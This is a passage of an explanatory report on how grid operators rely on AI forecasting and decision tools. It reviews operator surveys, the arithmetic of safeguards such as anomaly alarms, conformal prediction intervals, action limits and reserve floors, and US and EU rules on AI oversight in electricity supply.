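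Later in the day, the operator would settle on part of a plan and ask the software to handle the rest. The software would rerun the studies as forecasts changed and alert the operator if the plan stopped working. In an emergency, the operator would name a region and a time limit, perhaps under five minutes, and choose from the results.

Having to set these limits could keep operators involved, since they need some idea of the problem to ask for a useful plan. The design would probably help least in an emergency, when it deliberately gives operators little time to reconsider the AI's answer. The alerts could also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. Koster and colleagues haven't tested the design, so they have no evidence yet that it would keep operators involved.

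### Nordic operators

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, covers automation more generally. Svensson interviewed 18 people with experience of transmission, hydroelectric or nuclear control rooms and sent a questionnaire to Nordic transmission operators. Fifteen control-room staff completed it, out of an unknown number who received it.

Many interviewees worried that automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose their skills and then have to take over during a disturbance. One, from a transmission company, expected to be more withdrawn from everyday work and less comfortable when something went wrong. This closely matches the textbook description of the out-of-the-loop problem, perhaps partly because some interviewees already knew the theory. Eight of the 18 were human-factors specialists or researchers, who would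 know it well, so their concern, though informed, is not independent evidence for it.

The questionnaire gives a more practical picture:

| Statement about support tools | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with current tools | 27% | 60% |
| Current tools improve job performance | 40% | 40% |
| Optimistic about more automated tools | 60% | 20% |
| More automated tools will make tasks more efficient | 80% | 0% |

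There were 15 respondents, so 60% is nine people. The respondents were mostly optimistic about future tools but unhappy with the ones they had. They complained of bugs, tools introduced without proper training or testing, and alarm lists that gave many different events the same priority. One was frustrated by complicated systems that produce wrong answers or stop working "when we rely on them".

A power system analyst wrote, "We double-check everything", and described an ideal control room where staff would calculate once and trust the process. Another person, who works with balancing, spends much of the day validating forecasts and expects that burden to grow. Checking less would make sense once the tools were reliable, but staff might stop checking too early.

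The Nordic market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. If validating the forecast for one period took ten minutes, validating every forecast would take four hours a day under the old system and 16 under the new one. A balancing engineer told Svensson that everything would have to be automated because nobody could repeat the present manual work every 15 minutes. Even operators who remain properly sceptical could therefore end up accepting forecasts without checking them, for lack of time.

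Automation may also move decisions earlier. One interviewee expected operators to spend more effort choosing a calculation's input data and less on decisions close to real time. An error in that data would then have longer to affect the schedule before live readings exposed it. Another respondent wondered whether operators would keep practicing the manual procedures or forget how to work without automation.

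### Why self-reports and experiments disagree

Operators in these studies say they check, and Koster saw them do so, whereas students in Skitka's first experiment missed about two in five of the events their aid failed to announce. Both findings could be accurate, because the operators regard their tools as unreliable and are responsible for the result. The students' aid also failed often, so expertise and real consequences probably matter too.

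Memory also makes people's checking look better than it is. They remember the errors they caught and those that later caused visible trouble, but they can't remember an error they never learned about. If an operator catches a share $d$ of errors, and a share $v$ of the missed ones come to light later, the share of *known* errors that the operator caught is

$$\frac{d}{d + (1-d)\,v}$$

If an operator catches half of all errors, and one in ten of the errors they miss comes to light, they would honestly remember catching ten out of eleven. The smaller the share of missed errors that comes to light, the more they would overestimate how many they catch.

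The experiments with pilots and with the simulated chemical plant found similar gaps between what people report and what they do or know. So an operator who sincerely agrees that recommendations need checking may still approve them without checking.

Self-reports are better evidence about things operators can observe directly, such as whether they had training, whether a tool has a fallback, and whether they have time to validate a forecast. Operators can also describe workarounds that an experimenter would not think to test. Their complaints about tools and time are therefore more informative than their estimates of how well they would catch an error.

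If utilities kept records, researchers could use them to correct these memories. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, though this is one person's judgement rather than a survey result. The article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators have begun auditing utilities' use of AI.

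If the expert is right, most utilities could not tell whether an operator had accepted bad advice or the software had received bad data. TenneT's operator had to search several systems for the cause of a problem that had just occurred. A year later, without the original inputs, the operator would probably not find it.

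## Safeguards and the evidence for them

There is little evidence from real control rooms that safeguards for predictive AI work. Mathematics shows how well some software safeguards perform on average, but average performance is a poor guide to performance in a storm. The evidence for safeguards aimed at people comes mostly from experiments with students and volunteers. The trials closest to grid operation tested ACAT in the United States with one research engineer and GridOptions in the Netherlands with eight operators. Neither trial compared people with and without a safeguard.

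### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

An alarm can compare today's inputs with those in the training data. A common measure of the distance between them is

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ stands for today's inputs, $\mu$ for their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ for how much they vary and how they move together. Hard frost is ordinary in January and 16 hours of daylight are ordinary in June, but a day with both would be far from anything the model had learned.

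This alarm needs only the inputs, so it can go off before the forecast fails. PJM's training data contained no cold like that of Winter Storm Elliott, so the weather forecast alone would probably have triggered an alarm with a sensible threshold days ahead. The alarm would not have shown PJM's staff the size or direction of the error in the demand forecast.

The alarm stays silent when inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed, as in the spring of 2020. To detect that, operators have to track the errors themselves. One textbook method keeps a running total:

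$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 0.5)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest forecast error in standard deviations, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes 5. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the alarm goes off falsely about once in 930 forecasts and detects a lasting bias of one standard deviation after about ten. With daily forecasts, this is fast enough to catch a change in customers' habits but too slow for a storm. If PJM's daily errors had a standard deviation of 2%, $S_t$ would have reached 2.8 after the Friday of Winter Storm Elliott. It would have passed 5 on Saturday, after the peak that PJM needed to prepare for.

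False alarms are the main drawback. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. It advises companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. If one day in 100 is strange, and the alarm goes off on 80% of strange days and 5% of ordinary ones, only about one alarm in seven is real. Operators could easily start dismissing the alarms, as Enbridge's staff dismissed leak alarms.

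### Prediction intervals that adjust to recent errors

A method called conformal prediction turns any forecast into a prediction interval without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. An adaptive version for demand works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ past forecasts that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of each error, $s_i = |L_i - \hat{L}_i|$.
3. Choose the share of misses to accept, $\alpha$, and let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error.
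4. Report the interval from $\hat{L} - q$ to $\hat{L} + q$.
5. When the outcome is known, adjust the share used for the next interval and return to step 3:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method reacts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval.

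With 99 past errors and an $\alpha$ of 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the past ones, the interval will contain the outcome at least 95% of the time. Step 5 guarantees that, however much conditions change, the share of misses over $T$ forecasts stays within about $1/(\gamma T)$ of the target. For a year of hourly forecasts with $\gamma$ at 0.01, that margin is about 1.1 percentage points.

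But this guarantee holds only on average. A 5% miss rate allows 438 missed hours a year, and most of them could fall during bad weather.

The method also reacts weakly to a single large error. After one miss, $\alpha_t$ falls from 5% to 4.05%, and $q$ moves from the 95th smallest error to the 96th. A daily version at PJM would therefore have widened Saturday's interval very little after Friday's miss, even if somebody had added that miss to the list of past errors. After five misses in a row, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. That width fairly reflects the information available at that point, but nobody can use it to size a reserve. A larger $\gamma$ makes the method react faster, but also makes the interval infinite after fewer misses.

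The mathematics also can't show how operators will use the interval. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which signs of uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI. The review concerns language models, so a control-room trial would have to test whether operators hold more reserve when they see a wider interval.

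### Limits on permitted actions

If software controls equipment directly, its owner can define a set $U$ of permitted actions and replace any other action with the nearest permitted one:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert$$

Suppose a controller can change a region's generation by at most 50 megawatts every five minutes. If it misreads a sensor and pushes generation in the wrong direction, the error takes at least half an hour to reach 300 megawatts, and an operator might notice in that time. RAND's simulated players likewise made smaller mistakes when they could choose only nearby actions.

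The limit is most harmful in an emergency. After the loss of a 1,000-megawatt plant, the same controller would need 100 minutes to replace the missing power. The owner could allow larger steps in emergencies, but then a false emergency signal would also allow them.

If many controllers run the same software, the owner needs a limit on their combined action as well as on each controller. Forty controllers that each stay within 50 megawatts can together move 2,000 megawatts in the wrong direction in one step. Neither limit catches a controller that fails to act, since doing nothing is normally permitted.

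CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI does control equipment, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in. This works only if the person has time to act, so a threshold that hands over control ten seconds before the grid collapses would be too late.

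### Independent physics checks

Control room operators can test a neural network's predicted voltages against the power-flow equations, but this doesn't reveal dangerous cases that the network ranked as harmless. Engineers could look for these by running a random sample of the "harmless" cases through the ordinary solver.

Suppose the network dismisses nearly all of the 50 million possible pairs of failures on a large grid. At a tenth of a second each, the solver can check a sample of 30,000 dismissed pairs in 50 minutes. If it finds no dangerous pairs, up to one in 10,000 of those dismissed could still be dangerous at the usual 95% confidence level, which is up to 5,000 pairs. The sample is a good test of whether the network is badly wrong, but it can't establish that the list of dangerous pairs is complete.

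A physics check also depends on an accurate model of the grid. If that model shows a disconnected line in service, as MISO's did in 2003, the solver and a neural network trained on its results will both be wrong in the same way. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensor data, such as voltage readings. These readings can expose a mistake in the grid model because they don't depend on it. They can't verify a forecast of tomorrow's demand, because that demand can't be measured yet.

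### A reserve floor

With a reserve floor, the operator holds whichever is larger, the model's recommendation or a fixed minimum:

$$R = \max(R_{\text{model}},\, R_{\text{min}})$$

In the earlier worked example, a better forecast let the operator cut its ordinary reserve from 2,750 megawatts to 2,200, and a dynamic model then had to recognise about 39% of strange days to make up for the added risk. A floor lowers that requirement:

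| Floor | Chance of shortfall on a strange day the model misses | Share of strange days it must recognise to match the old risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (2,200 MW held) | 13.6% | 39% |
| 2,500 MW | 10.6% | 20% |
| 2,750 MW | 8.5% | 0% |

When the minimum reserve stays at its old level, the model can add reserve but never remove it, so it can only reduce the old risk. MISO's dynamic reserve works roughly this way.

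The floor of 2,500 megawatts gives up 300 of the 550 megawatts of reserve saved on ordinary days. If reserve costs an average of \$5 per megawatt per hour, that is about \$13 million a year. The operator pays this every year for protection it may need once a decade, so somebody will regularly propose lowering the floor. The formula prevents the model from lowering it, but managers could still do so after a few quiet years.

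A reserve floor can fail if grid congestion prevents delivery of the reserve or plants don't start. A floor set in megawatts also becomes less protective as the grid grows, unless the operator raises it.

### Training with planted failures

Trainers can insert errors into a tool's advice and see whether operators notice. Training needs to include both silent failures and plausible bad advice, because in an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with one didn't protect people against the other. The experiment did not involve grid operators.

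Planted errors are safest in a simulator, but operators expect problems there. The alternative is to plant errors during ordinary shifts and withdraw each one as soon as the operator responds. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

At the error rate in the earlier example, an operator would see three or four real errors a year. Planting one error every five shifts would add 36 a year, which should keep the operator expecting errors much more often than they really occur. The operator could then check more than ordinary days justify, but would also be better practised at checking when the weather worsens.

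The same exercise would measure over-reliance and give the company a record that hardly any other safeguard provides. With 50 operators, it would produce 1,800 planted errors a year. If operators caught 80% of them, the company would know its catch rate to within about two percentage points. It could also see whether the rate fell as operators got used to a tool.

A planted error could go undetected and cause a real one. Operators might also assume that a real error is part of the exercise. PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid*, a brochure from the laboratory that tested ACAT, offers help with training in critical thinking and awareness of bias, along with a simulated control room for studying operators. It reports no results from the training.

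### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who has to commit to a plan before seeing the software's recommendation can't accept that recommendation without thinking. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, teams committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they seldom over-relied on the AI. But no teams saw the AI's answer first, so the tournaments can't show whether the order reduced over-reliance.

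Committing to a plan before seeing the advice can also make people defend a bad plan, especially if some of the advice agrees with it. In a control room, this safeguard might therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

The main drawback is the time this takes, so a company might require it for only two recommendations a shift, chosen at random. At five minutes each, they would take ten minutes and give operators some regular practice. The company would probably have to drop the rule in an emergency, when operators would be most tempted to accept recommendations unchecked. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people with limited time and attention may default to a model's output without verifying it.

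Scoring the results of a trial is hard because operators can often solve a grid problem in several ways. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* proposes three measures: the time until a plan is in place, a penalty for the number and size of the changes, and a penalty for equipment outside its limits. Having operators decide before they see the advice would almost certainly increase the time. The practice would be worth using if it reduced the penalty for breached limits enough in cases where the advice was bad.

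### Explanations

Explanations are a popular safeguard, but they can increase over-reliance. An explanation may persuade people to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Suppose a control room receives 20,000 recommendations a year and 20 are wrong:

| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 1,998 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| With explanations | 599 (3%) | 14 (70%) |

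In this invented example, explanations stop operators from rejecting about 1,400 correct recommendations, and the control room's overall accuracy rises. But operators also accept four more wrong recommendations. If one of those contributes to a blackout, the explanations will have done more harm than good.

Explanations both helped and misled people in the trivia tournaments. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models' citations, structured answers and confident tone can make them seem authoritative even when the content is false. They also describe software that explains only its top prediction when the model's confidence is high, and explains the alternatives as well when it is low. A grid operator could then see the case for a cold front at noon beside the case for one at six. This would not help when a model is confident and wrong, as PJM's models might have been before Elliott.

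CISA recommends that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but says in the same guidance that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. Companies could test a tool before buying it by showing operators explanations of both correct and deliberately wrong recommendations and comparing how often they accept each.

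### Practice without the aid

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that losing a skill matters little when the skill is narrow, the tool is highly reliable and mistakes do little harm, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. Routine demand forecasting in settled weather may come close to meeting those conditions, but rerouting power during a storm does not.

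Each operator would spend about nine shifts a year in a simulator if one shift in 20 were set aside for practice without the aid. A control room with 50 operators would need two or three more to cover for them. Switching the aid off during real shifts instead would avoid the need for extra staff, but those shifts would lose the aid's benefits. Skitka's students handled about five more events in 100 with their aid than without it. At that rate, operators who went without the aid one shift in 20 would handle about one fewer event in every 400.

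Regular practice would also show a company whether its manual fallback still works. In the Nordic countries it may not, because shorter trading periods leave less time for manual work. More practice can't fix a manual method that has become too slow. None of the experiments described earlier shows how much practice operators need.

### NERC's rules on alarms and data

FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently in the 2003 blackout, and NERC eventually required warnings of such failures. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires every transmission operator and balancing authority in its jurisdiction to have a monitor that notifies their system operators when the alarm software fails. NERC requires the same of reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

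NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples of ways to detect a failure of alarm software. In a typical design, the alarm program sends a signal every few seconds, and the monitor sounds a warning if the signal stops. The monitor may be part of the same control system, but it must not fail along with the alarm software.

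A signal that proves only that the program is running would not have revealed that FirstEnergy's alarm program had frozen. A better monitor would send a test alarm through the whole program and check that it comes out. It could have warned FirstEnergy's operators within a minute or so.

The standard also requires companies to have procedures for judging live data. According to NERC, these might flag readings that are out of range, have not changed for too long, or were entered by hand, and the control room must be able to see the flags. Transmission operators need similar procedures for analyses such as state estimation. These procedures might check whether the program found a solution and how well it matches live readings.

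These rules apply to AI only where it supplies the data or analysis that they cover. A heartbeat monitor would not react to a demand forecast that arrives on time but is 9,000 megawatts too low. Companies can use operator logs, printouts or system specifications to prove that they have an alarm monitor. They don't have to show how quickly operators notice its warning or what they do next.

### CISA's guidance

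CISA and its partners cover AI much more directly. They advise companies to:

- log the inputs and outputs of AI systems, so that staff can trace a decision afterwards;
- set thresholds at which a process goes back to software without AI;
- demand that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and let customers switch AI features off;
- test AI away from live equipment first.

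The guidance also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. CAISO's Genie only advises staff, so it would probably be acceptable under this guidance, but an error Genie misses could still affect safety.

All of this is voluntary. The guidance also has little on how a company could tell whether its staff over-rely on AI. In one fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures, aiming for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It could meet all three targets even if its staff stopped checking the AI altogether. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the US standards institute, NIST, help define standards for validating AI on the grid. These could include a measure of over-reliance, but CSIS doesn't specifically ask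 for one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The oversight rules name automation bias and require systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed.

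These requirements won't apply to electricity supply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to install new systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

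The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for efficiency, automation or convenience, and not for safety, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Most of the software examined in the earlier sections would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because their link to harm is not direct, though it acknowledges that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. That reasoning would also exclude PJM's forecasts before Elliott, since a bad forecast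 usually causes damage only after other software or people act on it.

Another example is AI that warns a control room of possible outages. The European Commission excludes it because it is one precaution among several, and notes that a false warning doesn't create an outage. This reasoning overlooks omission errors. A missed warning can do far more harm than a false one.

The boundary of the high-risk category is not entirely clear. The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines include AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but exclude AI that looks for anomalies so that a human operator can check them. A developer could reasonably describe the same product either way. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the high-risk category for infrastructure a narrow gateway. Agence Europe's *European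 Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft in May 2026. The definition has changed since then, so the examples may change too.

One duty does cover ordinary forecasting tools. Companies that develop or use any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A company could therefore comply by running a course, without checking whether its operators can recognise a bad forecast.

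### New York and Connecticut

In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in November. The commission will review which types of AI they use and how, and will draw on the reports when it considers future rules. The order doesn't require utilities to change how they use AI.

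The reports could establish which tools are in use, but a list of tools doesn't show how often they are wrong or how often staff catch the errors. The list may also omit some of the most influential forecasts, because the order covers utilities, while a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, balances the state's grid.

Connecticut has not gone as far. In October its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols for its use and the vendors involved. WSHU partly describes this as a review of the regulator's own AI, but the remarks it quotes from Tong are about utilities.

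The petition by itself does not require utilities to do anything. If the regulator grants it, the question about human oversight could produce the most useful answers, provided that utilities have to give figures. A utility could truthfully say that "an operator approves every recommendation" even if its operators check none of them. The number of wrong recommendations that operators rejected last year, and the number they accepted, would show whether operators were checking.
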